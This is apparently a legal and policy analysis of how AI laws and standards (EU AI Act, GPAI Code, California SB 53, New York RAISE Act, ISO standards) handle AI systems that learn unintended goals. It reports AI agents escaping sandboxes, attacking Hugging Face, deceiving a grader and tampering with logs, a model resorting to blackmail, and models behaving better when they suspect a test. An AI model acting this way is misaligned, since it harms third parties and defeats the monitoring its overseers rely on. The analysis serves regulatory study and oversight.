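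ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists a further planned amendment that would add terms for agentic AI. Its drafters may find it odd that clause 3.1.1 of the existing standard defines an AI agent as an automated entity that acts "to achieve its goals" without mentioning who defined them. The European standards body CEN has adopted ISO/IEC 22989 without modification, so an engineer in the EU may work under a statute that omits "human-defined" and with a European standard that includes it.

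### Could a learned aim take a system outside the definition?

Suppose a statute imposes a duty on AI developers and uses the federal definition of artificial intelligence in section 9401(3), which covers systems that make decisions for human-defined objectives. The company that built the warehouse robot might argue that no human had defined the robot's objective of driving to the loading door. On that reading, the robot was not legally artificial intelligence when it injured the worker, and the company never had the duty.

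This argument applies the definition to each decision, but section 9401(3) describes a type of system. It requires only that the system *can* make decisions for human-defined objectives. The company gave the robot such an objective by rewarding deliveries to the blue bay, and the robot made those deliveries throughout training.

A defendant could still answer that the robot was never working for the blue bay, even in training. That may well be true, but Maier and colleagues argue that no realistic training process produces a model that fully satisfies its training objective. If every gap between the specified and the learned objective disqualified a system, the definition would cover very little machine learning. Yet the same section of the U.S. Code defines machine learning as "an application of artificial intelligence" in which systems learn "without being explicitly programmed", so Congress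 evidently meant to include systems whose behaviour nobody had written out.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, offers some further support. It adopted the definition in section 9401(3) and also covered powerful models that could pose a serious risk by "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight". The order apparently treated human-defined objectives as compatible with a loss of human control. This is modest evidence, because the clause could also refer to people who use a model to evade oversight.

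The defendant's reading would also be unworkable, which would give a court good reason to avoid it. A regulator would have to establish what the robot was really pursuing before knowing whether the law applied. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can settle that question objectively, and a developer could benefit from that uncertainty by not examining its system's behaviour.

The reply is slightly weaker for ISO/IEC 22989. Its definition refers to a system that "generates" outputs for human-defined objectives, without the word "can", which makes it easier to argue that the actual output matters. But the developer's reward is still a human-defined objective, and the outputs result from training on it. A standard also has less legal force than a statute unless a law or contract refers to it.

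The OECD describes language models as having been given the objective to "predict the next word". If that training objective counts as human-defined, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had a human-defined objective simply because people chose how to train them. On this reading, the term "human-defined" excludes hardly any machine-learning system, and readers can infer almost nothing from it about what a system will do.

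The defendant would have a better case if no person had written the objective, as when one AI system designs the reward function for a new one, which may become common. The OECD would trace the new system's objective back to the people who began the process. Section 9401(3) does not mention tracing, and "human-defined" is a strange description of a reward function that no human has read. A court could still find a human-defined objective in the original instruction to build the new system, but it would have to stretch the words further.

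"Explicit or implicit" avoids this dispute because it covers an objective no matter who defined it. This is especially useful in California, where section 1714.46 stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. If that section said "human-defined" instead, a defendant might try to escape the rule by claiming that a system with its own aim was not AI. The federal phrase, "human-defined", has less direct effect because section 9401 defines terms only for a chapter on federal AI research and coordination, so it matters mainly when other laws borrow it.

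### Objectives and intended purpose in the EU

Recital 12 of the AI Act states that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose "in a specific context", which seems to fit the warehouse robot. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider is roughly the developer, meaning the body that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The robot's intended purpose would be to carry parcels to the blue bay, but its objective, judging by its behaviour, was to reach the loading door.

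The European Commission seems to have meant a milder difference between a system's objectives and its intended purpose. In its guidelines, objectives are internal to the system and concern the tasks it performs, while the intended purpose is external and includes the setting where people will use it. In the Commission's example, the objective of a company's virtual assistant may be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, and its intended purpose may be to help a particular department with its work. The objective in this example serves the purpose. The Commission does not discuss an objective that works against the purpose, although nothing in the recital excludes one.

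Its account of implicit objectives fits unspecified aims better. These are goals that nobody has stated but that people can deduce from a system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. They may arise from training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. This definition is close to the behavioural sense of a learned objective. The reference to interaction may also cover aims that appear only in use, as when OpenAI's agents tried to fool a grader.

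The Commission writes in its guidelines that AI systems "are designed to operate according to one or more objectives", so a provider might object that nobody designed its system to pursue an accidental goal. Article 3(1) gives this objection little support because the word "designed" there applies to the system's autonomy, not its objectives. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

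### What the change leaves open

Dropping "human-defined" probably brought few new systems within the law, because most systems already had some objective that people had defined. The main benefit is that nobody has to argue about whether people defined a system's objective. Objectives are only one of seven elements in the EU definition, and the guidelines rely mostly on another, the system's capacity to infer. They exclude basic data processing, some optimisation methods and simple prediction because these systems have too little capacity to infer.

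They also exclude a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by preset rules, although winning at chess is a clear objective. The OECD, by contrast, uses the chess computer Deep Blue to illustrate how an AI system can reason, so two texts that share a phrase about objectives can still cover different systems.

The definition also does not require anyone to find out what a system's objective is. The Commission's guidelines explain that people may deduce implicit objectives from behaviour, but do not make anyone responsible for this. A system meets Article 3(1) whether or not its provider has examined what it tends to pursue. The Commission adds that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. The OECD also deliberately left liability out of its definition. It holds that responsibility ultimately rests with humans and leaves each country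 to decide how to assign it.

Article 3 has about seventy definitions. It does not define "objective", but it defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. By that definition, the warehouse robot performed badly in the new building, even though it reached the door skilfully. An inspector could record the failure in the Act's terms, but would have no defined term for what the robot was doing instead. Any obligation to investigate that behaviour must come from other parts of the Act, and the Act's safety rules for high-risk systems depend heavily on the intended purpose.

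## Can safety assessment built on an intended purpose catch an unintended goal?

Product-safety law makes a manufacturer first state what its product is for. The manufacturer then lists how the product could hurt people, both in that use and in likely mistaken uses. It designs out the hazards it can, adds guards against others and warns buyers about any remaining risk. It tests the product before sale and collects accident reports afterwards.

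This method suits a circular saw, which hurts people when a part breaks or somebody uses it carelessly. An engineer can list most of the ways that could happen. But the warehouse robot injured a worker while all its parts were working and its owner was using it to deliver parcels, as instructed.

The EU's AI Act applies the same method to systems it classes as high-risk, either because of their use, such as screening job applicants, or because they belong to a regulated product, such as a medical device. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) traces the Act's central term, "intended purpose", to EU product-safety law and adds that the term fits general-purpose AI awkwardly, since a chatbot has no single purpose. The robot should be an easier case, because its maker can state its purpose in one sentence.

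### When the duties start, and whether they reach the robot

In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Recital 2 gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. The first date below comes from the EU's new machinery regulation, and the rest come from the Omnibus, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full.

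| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the old Machinery Directive |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products; equivalent rules for machinery must apply by this date |
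| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Other systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. An older recruitment tool could therefore remain exempt even if it has a wrong aim that nobody has noticed.

The Omnibus removed machines from most of the AI Act's direct requirements and told the Commission to write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes this as a reorganisation of the duties and warns that their effectiveness will depend on what the Commission writes. The new rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements, so the Act is still the best guide to what the robot's maker will have to do.

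The robot might not count as high-risk. An AI system can qualify as high-risk by being a "safety component" of a product. Under the amended definition, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks. The provider determines that purpose, and the robot's maker would say its software exists to deliver parcels. The definition also covers components whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people. Driving skilfully to the wrong place is arguably a failure, since the Act measures performance by the intended purpose, but no court has decided this.

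A further condition is that the product must need an assessment by an outside body. For machine learning, the Machinery Regulation requires that assessment only for systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions. If learned software chose only the robot's routes, and a conventional scanner stopped it when people were near, the robot could fall outside the high-risk regime.

### The robot, step by step

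Suppose that the robot is covered after all, by the AI Act's duties or by close copies of them.

| Step in the AI Act | What it involves | Would it catch the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose (Article 3) | Stating the use, its context and its conditions | No |
| Foreseeable misuse (Article 3) | Anticipating wrong uses | No, the customer used the robot correctly |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Finding and reducing known and reasonably foreseeable risks | Only if somebody thinks of this one |
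| Testing (Article 9) | Testing before sale against metrics set in advance | Only with the bay and the door apart |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Possibly |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Letting people notice odd behaviour and stop the system | If somebody is watching and reacts in time |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Collecting and analysing data from use | Yes, after the first wrong trips |
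| Substantial modification (Article 3) | Reassessing after certain unplanned changes | No, the robot did not change |

The maker's technical documentation would describe the objective the maker specified rather than the one the robot pursues. Annex IV of the Act, which lists what the documentation must contain, requires a description of what the system is "designed to optimise for". The maker must also describe "foreseeable unintended outcomes", but no item on the list requires a description of what the trained robot's behaviour tends toward.

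The EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines misuse as a *use* that departs from the intended purpose because of foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the European Union's Machinery Regulation, defines it more narrowly, mentioning only "readily predictable human behaviour". Driving to the loading door fits neither definition, and it was not what the maker meant by intended use. The learned objective therefore seems to be neither intended use nor misuse.

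The wording of the Act's *Article 9* only partly supports this. The provider must identify the risks a system can pose when someone uses it in accordance with its intended purpose, and the customer was using the robot that way. The injury therefore falls within the risks of intended use, even though the robot's behaviour was not intended. But the duty covers only known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and a provider that has watched thousands of deliveries go perfectly has little reason to suspect a risk involving the door.

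A maker could try to narrow the intended purpose to buildings where the bay adjoins the door, but would have to know about the problem to think of this. Even then, the narrower purpose would not help much, because the maker could easily foresee a customer putting the bay somewhere else.

Human oversight depends on overseers understanding what they see. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that they be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" and halt the system. But a robot pursuing an unintended goal can steer smoothly between racks and look normal until it passes the bay. OpenAI's ExploitGym run in June 2026 showed that even an alert may not be enough.

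Monitoring would work better here. A provider that counts parcels arriving at the bay would see the count fall to zero on the first day. The Act also defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to serious harm, so the provider could not avoid reporting the injury by arguing that nothing had malfunctioned. But monitoring detects only problems that appear in the data the provider chooses to collect. Delivery records would not reveal the robot that delivers every parcel correctly while locking other machines out of the charger.

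The last step, substantial modification, concerns unplanned changes to the system that affect its compliance or alter its intended purpose, but the robot's parameters were the same in both buildings. A person who repurposes a system can face heavy consequences. CEE Legal Matters reports that a company that uses Microsoft's Copilot to screen CVs, in breach of Microsoft's terms, might become the legal provider of a high-risk system. No similar rule applies when a system turns out to have been pursuing an unintended goal.

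### Why a passing grade says little

Article 9 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the intended purpose. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether the robot learned to seek the bay or the door. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result | seeks bay) / P(result | seeks door).

In the training building both robots behave identically, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds never move.

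Adding a few other buildings helps less than one might expect. Let q be the share of possible test layouts in which the bay and the door are apart. The chance that n randomly chosen layouts include at least one of these is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 2%, testing 50 layouts gives a 64% chance of including at least one separated layout, and the assessor needs 149 layouts to reach 95%. Even if the test includes separated layouts, a robot that goes to the wrong place in all of them and is perfect everywhere else can still average about 98% successful deliveries. It would pass a 95% threshold even though its failures are completely predictable from the layout.

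A good assessor would therefore choose test layouts where features that coincided in training appear separately, and set a different threshold for each kind of layout. For this robot, one extra building would be enough. Article 9 permits such tests but does not require them. Article 10, on data, is a better legal basis. It requires data sets to take account of the particular setting where people will use the system, as far as the intended purpose requires. If the robot is meant for warehouses in general, data from a single building seems inadequate. This seems to be the Act's most useful pre-market duty for goal misgeneralization, because a provider can fulfil it without having to guess which wrong goal the system might learn. But no provider can vary everything, and a little variation may not be enough, as with the cheese in the maze.

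Another weakness of testing is that a recruitment system built on a language model might behave better under assessment than in use. Claude Opus 4, for example, behaved better when it wrote that it was probably being tested.

### Standards for harm without malfunction

Traditional functional safety deals with failures in parts of a control system. The machinery standard ISO 13849, for instance, grades safety functions partly by the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The robot's trip to the door does not affect that probability, because no component failed. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that ISO 13849 and its counterpart IEC 62061 presuppose behaviour that is defined, traceable and repeatable. The robot's behaviour may well be repeatable, since its parameters are fixed, but its maker has no correct definition of what it will do.

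Carmakers met the same difficulty with driver assistance. Even when every sensor works, an emergency braking system may misclassify a metal sign as an obstacle and brake hard on a motorway. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It deals with unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, rather than faults, and from foreseeable misuse.

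The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers first look for *triggering conditions*, circumstances that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour, and change the design or restrict its use in response. They then use simulation, varied tests and road driving to search for hazardous scenarios they have not thought of, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. For the robot, the triggering condition is a bay that stands apart from the door. Before the accident, this was an unknown hazardous scenario, the kind the standard directs developers to search for.

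A wrong learned goal does not quite fit the standard's terms. A functional insufficiency is either a gap in the specification or a limit in technical capability, but the robot's destination was correctly specified and the robot was able to reach it. An engineer could stretch "capability" to include generalising properly. The mismatch matters little in practice, because the method starts from dangerous behaviour in a scenario and does not require anyone to identify the goal behind it. Two other limits are more serious. ISO 21448 applies to road vehicles, so the maker of a warehouse robot can only borrow its method. A search for unknown scenarios is also limited by the arithmetic above, and in this case nobody knows q.

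The general AI standards require much less scrutiny of what a system pursues. In ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems for AI, "objectives" are mainly the organisation's, such as targets for fairness or safety. The standard includes controls for documenting intended use, for testing and for monitoring. ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, builds on a general standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which are also the organisation's. A company could follow both standards conscientiously without examining what goal its robot had learned to pursue.

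NIST's voluntary framework comes closer to catching an unintended goal. It also starts with intended purposes, but it calls for organisations to document how far results generalise beyond the conditions of development and to track unanticipated and emergent risks. Under it, the robot's maker would have had to write down that all its evidence came from one building, and a careful customer might have noticed.

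In the EU, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The others, including the standards on risk management and robustness, were still in development. These remaining standards could require tests that distinguish a goal from its proxies, which would probably do more to catch unintended goals than any change to the Act's definitions.

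### Are the open-ended duties enough?

Defenders of purpose-based assessment have a good case, because without an intended purpose there would be no basis for calling the trip to the door wrong. The Act also covers some risks beyond the declared use. Providers must use monitoring data to evaluate "other risks possibly arising", a duty worded without reference to purpose or misuse. Recital 65 includes risks from the interaction between a system and its environment, which fits the second building well. Under Article 82, authorities can order action against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

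Robustness is the most promising of these pre-sale duties. Article 15, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. A bay at the far end of a hall is a different layout, not an error, fault or inconsistency in the ordinary sense. But Recital 75 adds "unexpected situations" to the list, and a court could use that to read the article broadly. Even then, "as resilient as possible" gives a test engineer no number to meet. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the robustness provisions.

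The monitoring duty has a drafting gap, because Article 9 requires measures against the known and foreseeable risks identified under point (a), while risks revealed by monitoring fall under point (c). The gap is probably harmless, since a risk is known once monitoring has revealed it, and the provider must repeat the whole process throughout the system's life. But the drafting does confirm that the provider responds after the system's aim has become apparent in use. That delay may be tolerable when a robot misplaces parcels, but preventing the worker's injury would have required finding the risk earlier.

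So the defence is right about what the Act permits regulators to demand, but it is weaker as a prediction of what providers will do, because the duties that apply before sale depend on somebody suspecting the problem or testing widely enough to find it by chance.

### Limiting what the system does

Some rules avoid this dependence by restricting behaviour directly. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour must not cause it to act "beyond its defined task and movement space". If the area by the loading door lay outside that space, the robot would break the rule by going there, whatever goal it was pursuing. The regulation also requires autonomous mobile machines to work in a protected zone or to detect people and obstacles nearby. A reliable scanner would have protected the worker without correcting the robot's goal.

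The first of these rules may not cover the robot. Intertek notes that the regulation never explicitly defines self-evolving behaviour, and a robot whose parameters stay fixed after training does not obviously evolve. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* favours a broader reading that could include pre-trained models if they adapt during operation. The regulation's risk-assessment clause is less helpful because it refers to hazards foreseeable as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, and nobody intended the robot to seek doors.

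The Omnibus added another approach to the AI Act, which since 2 December 2026 has banned certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to produce such material and those that lack adequate safeguards and whose design or training makes it a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A regulator can check reproducibility by running the system, without settling what anyone meant it to do. The robot's trip to the door would be reproducible on every run in the second building, though its maker could still dispute whether it was foreseeable. For now, this test applies only to systems that generate such material. Software that screens job applicants has no movement space to restrict, and the high-risk rules contain no comparable test for it.

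## Do the rules for the most capable models cover unintended goals?

An inspector can fault the warehouse robot for missing the blue bay because its maker declared what the robot was for. A general-purpose model has no such declared purpose. One customer uses it to translate letters and another to look for flaws in a bank's software, and its developer cannot list every use in advance. Legislators therefore needed another way to describe what could go wrong. They began with capabilities, meaning what a model can do, and the EU added *propensities*, meaning what a model tends to do.

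Two models may be equally able to break into a company's servers, even if only one of them does it without being told to. A capability test would give both the same score. OpenAI ran ExploitGym to measure hacking skill, but the attack on Hugging Face revealed a tendency that the test was not designed to measure.

The robot itself falls outside the rules in this section, which cover only models trained with enormous computing power. The EU presumes that a model belongs in its strictest category if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶.

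### The EU's list of tendencies

The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do this. Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. Following the Code helps a company demonstrate compliance with the Act but is not conclusive evidence of it. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that these duties would bind only 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

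Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The chapter defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists misalignment with human intent or values, deception, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking among the possible causes. The definition applies regardless of how the model acquired its aim, so it covers aims that nobody chose.

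An appendix lists ten propensities as possible sources of risk, beginning with "misalignment with human intent". Others include a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, for instance to deceive, and "harmful resistance to goal modification". The list also includes "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in the same position would have, and "colluding" with other AI systems. The drafters finished the list a year before OpenAI's agents organised themselves on a message board and attacked a company that many of the agents recognised as off limits.

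The drafters put "goal-pursuing", "power-seeking" and "colluding" in quotation marks, and they describe propensities as tendencies to behave in certain ways. An official can therefore apply the list without deciding whether a model has goals in any deeper sense.

The chapter does not specify whose intent counts when judging whether a model is misaligned, though a developer and a user may want different things. The reporting duties offer a partial answer. Before release, a signatory must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must describe the model's propensities and how the company intends it to operate, including the principles it should follow and the requests it should refuse. This gives officials something close to both the learned objective and the intended one in a single document, which the rules for high-risk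 systems do not provide. The Code does not expressly require the company to compare the two.

### Where the Code falls back on capabilities

Under the Code, signatories evaluate a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Affordances are what a model's setting lets it do, such as through the tools it can use. Signatories must also describe propensities in the Model Report, which makes it hard to read "and/or" as permission to test capabilities alone. The Code also requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviours, which assessments against an intended purpose tend not to include. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise explains that providers must examine sources of risk beyond capabilities.

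Propensities become optional when the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four risks, it must define tiers "in terms of model capabilities", and it *may* add propensities. A sensible argument for this is that a model that cannot hack will not hack, whatever its goals, and that skill is easier to measure than inclination. But this argument stops helping once every leading model can hack, because safety then depends largely on what a model tends to do and on the safeguards around it. The Code leaves each company to decide how much of a bad tendency is acceptable.

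An exemption from outside evaluation has the same weakness. A company can use it if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on capability benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, but for propensities there only have to be no *known* differences that would foreseeably raise the risk. A less capable model that had picked up a worse aim in training could qualify, because nobody would have looked for the aim.

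The Code also requires most of its paperwork when a model is released. OpenAI never intended to sell the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so the company would not have had to submit a Model Report on it. Signatories do promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including through lighter tests during development at points they choose. They also promise to build sandboxes, isolated environments for running models, but the stated reason is to stop a model from copying out its own weights. OpenAI's agents left their sandboxes and attacked other companies without taking any weights.

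### California and New York

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, including carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

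An unintended goal might lead a model to do something close to evading control, but the framework does not have to cover a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways, only whether it has dangerous capabilities, which is what the thresholds concern. The transparency report that accompanies a new model must state its intended uses but has no heading for what else the model tends to do.

SB 53 is stronger on models that a company has not released. The developer's framework must address catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", and the developer must regularly send a summary of its assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. If OpenAI's research model was above the computing threshold, this duty probably applied to it months before EU regulators would have asked for a Model Report.

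SB 53's weak point is enforcement. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general must rely on whistleblowers, the press and suspicion. This objection seems right, and it matters especially for a model's propensities, because few outsiders ever see how an unreleased model behaves.

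New York's governor signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with language that closely follows California's law, often word for word. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official code (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026), so it did not apply during the summer's incidents. Under the amendment, as published by the New York State Senate, developers must file disclosure statements and an office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but injured people cannot sue under the Act.

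### Would the summer's incidents count?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define the same four kinds of "critical safety incident". The Code sorts incidents mainly by harm. It has no separate category for loss of control or deception, though it does cover a model exfiltrating its own weights.

| Reportable incident | Deadline | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU Code:** serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and self-exfiltration of weights | 5 days | Probably | Probably |
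| **Both states:** unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of model weights that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | No | No |
| **Both states:** harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Same | No, on known losses | No, on known losses |
| **Both states:** loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | Same | No | No |
| **Both states:** deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same | Arguably | No |

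The third state category, loss of control, does not cover the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI's agents injured nobody, even though they escaped their isolation and did things that, in the company's words, "no human directed". The catastrophic-risk category does not apply either, since no account of the damage comes near the $1 billion threshold. An analysis by the California State Assembly notes that lost equity value, such as a fall in a company's share price, does not count toward that figure.

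The remaining issue is deception. According to METR, the agents worked for days to trick the grader and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests "designed to elicit this behavior" probably does not apply. Two other elements are more doubtful. First, OpenAI could argue that a grader marks a test and is not part of its "controls or monitoring". But the agents believed that this grader would inspect their transcripts, which is a kind of monitoring, and the statute does not seem to require the deception to succeed. Second, OpenAI could argue that an attack with limited damage did not demonstrate a materially increased risk of a billion-dollar disaster. A regulator would answer that the company itself called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. The regulator's reading is slightly better, but a court could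 rule either way.

Anthropic's models broke into real systems without, on the company's account, trying to mislead Anthropic. None of the four state categories fits them.

The senator who sponsored SB 53 seems to have expected broader coverage. His press release gives "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents and leaves out the conditions about injury and scale. The press release also says the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI.

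The EU category is a better fit, but a company could argue that a breach exposing limited data was not a serious incident. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires serious harm, for instance to health, property or fundamental rights, and under the Code the Act's definitions prevail. But the Code's drafters clearly thought a serious breach could qualify, since they gave it a deadline.

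The deadlines run from different moments. Under the Code, the five days begin when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI made that connection on 20 July, so an initial report would have been due by 25 July. California's fifteen days run from "discovering" the incident, so the deadline would have been 4 August if the attack counted as one. New York's 72 hours can start as soon as a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it has not yet reached that conclusion.

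New York's wording would matter in a case like OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the alert of 27 June to agents using a message board to move through OpenAI's network. Hugging Face had not yet been harmed, so the alert could not have triggered a deadline for reporting that attack. It is less clear whether the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own server was already a serious breach under the Code.

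The public has no right to see whether either company filed a report in California, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. The state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

### What can a developer show about a model's aims?

Behavioural tests are the main evidence. A developer can put a model in simulated situations where it would gain from pursuing a wrong aim, or have testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It can also train a "model organism", a model with a planted flaw, to check whether its tests would find the flaw. The Code lists all these methods.

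Outside audits make such results more credible. Under the Code, evaluators may need access to a model's internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. By comparison, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had six days on OpenAI's premises for METR's investigation. They took no payment from the company, which supports their independence, but their investigation did not cover OpenAI's earlier training incidents or its own investigation process.

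A developer can also look back through a model's training, as OpenAI did after the attack. This gives better evidence of a learned tendency than a single test, because it can show the behaviour increasing during training. But OpenAI tuned its monitoring tools for the review with hindsight, so the tools it had at the time might have caught less. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lists alignment auditing and more monitoring of models' reasoning among the company's plans.

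Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, could in principle reveal an aim that a model never displays, but it cannot yet support a legal case on its own. Results from Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that a model can carry out a task by more than one internal route, so an expert who found no trace of a bad aim in one place could not rule it out elsewhere.

Another problem with all the behavioural evidence is that a model may recognise a test. The Code's definition of deception includes a model's "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing", and signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to minimise the risk.

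Suppose that a model with a wrong aim recognises a particular kind of test with probability r and then always behaves well. If it takes the tests for real, it misbehaves in each one with probability m. The chance that it passes n tests of that kind is

P(n passes | wrong aim) = r + (1 − r)(1 − m)ⁿ.

More tests shrink the second term toward zero but do not change r. Even if a model with the right aim always passes, a clean record can multiply the odds that a model has the right aim by at most 1/r. If r is 80%, an assessor who starts at even odds can never get above 56%, however many tests the model passes. Trying more layouts would eventually have exposed the warehouse robot, but here more tests of the same kind cannot raise the assessor's confidence past this limit.

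The blackmail experiment with Claude Opus 4 suggests how much suspecting a test can change a model's behavior. The model resorted to blackmail 55% of the time when it thought the situation was real and 7% of the time when it suspected a test. At those rates, and if trials are independent, a model that believed the scenario would complete ten trials in a row without blackmail about once in 3,000 attempts, while a model that suspected a test would do so almost half the time.

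But recognising a test does not always improve behaviour. OpenAI's agents recognised that they were in an evaluation, and their reasoning about the grader led them further into Hugging Face's systems. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package after persuading itself that its surroundings were simulated. Bad results are therefore also hard to interpret, because a developer can say that the model thought it was playing a game. That defence is weak when the damage is real but has some force when the only evidence comes from a simulation.

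Evidence from ordinary use avoids much of this difficulty because users' real tasks contain few clues that suggest a test, although a model could still mistake a real task for one. The Code requires signatories to monitor models after release and to give outside evaluators access to them, and it suggests privacy-preserving logs of inputs and outputs. However, customers have already been exposed to the model by the time this evidence is available.

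### The Commission's first inquiry

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Drawing on that report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

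Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not publicly name the companies, but said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, which goes further than the Code's sandbox commitment. None of the three topics is directly about the models' goals. That may be a practical choice, since an official can more easily establish whether a sandbox failed than why an agent tried to leave it.

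People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose report Stanciuc summarises, that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. They also said the Commission had asked whether the breaches affected any organisation based in the EU. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

### Does the AI Act reach a test that goes wrong?

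Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act does not cover models before release, and the text gives them good support. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models before they reach the market. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On this reading, the case against OpenAI largely fails at the start, because its agents were taking a test and the model behind most of them was never for sale. The exclusion lets companies experiment without first satisfying a regulator, and it would give them little certainty if it lapsed whenever an experiment failed.

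On the opposing reading, the Commission would be punishing a failure to assess risks during internal research. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could count as such a failure. Article 55 supports this reading because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from the *development* of their models as well as from sale and use. The Code's recitals are more explicit, referring to development "before and after a model has been placed on the market", but they carry less weight because a voluntary code cannot extend the Act.

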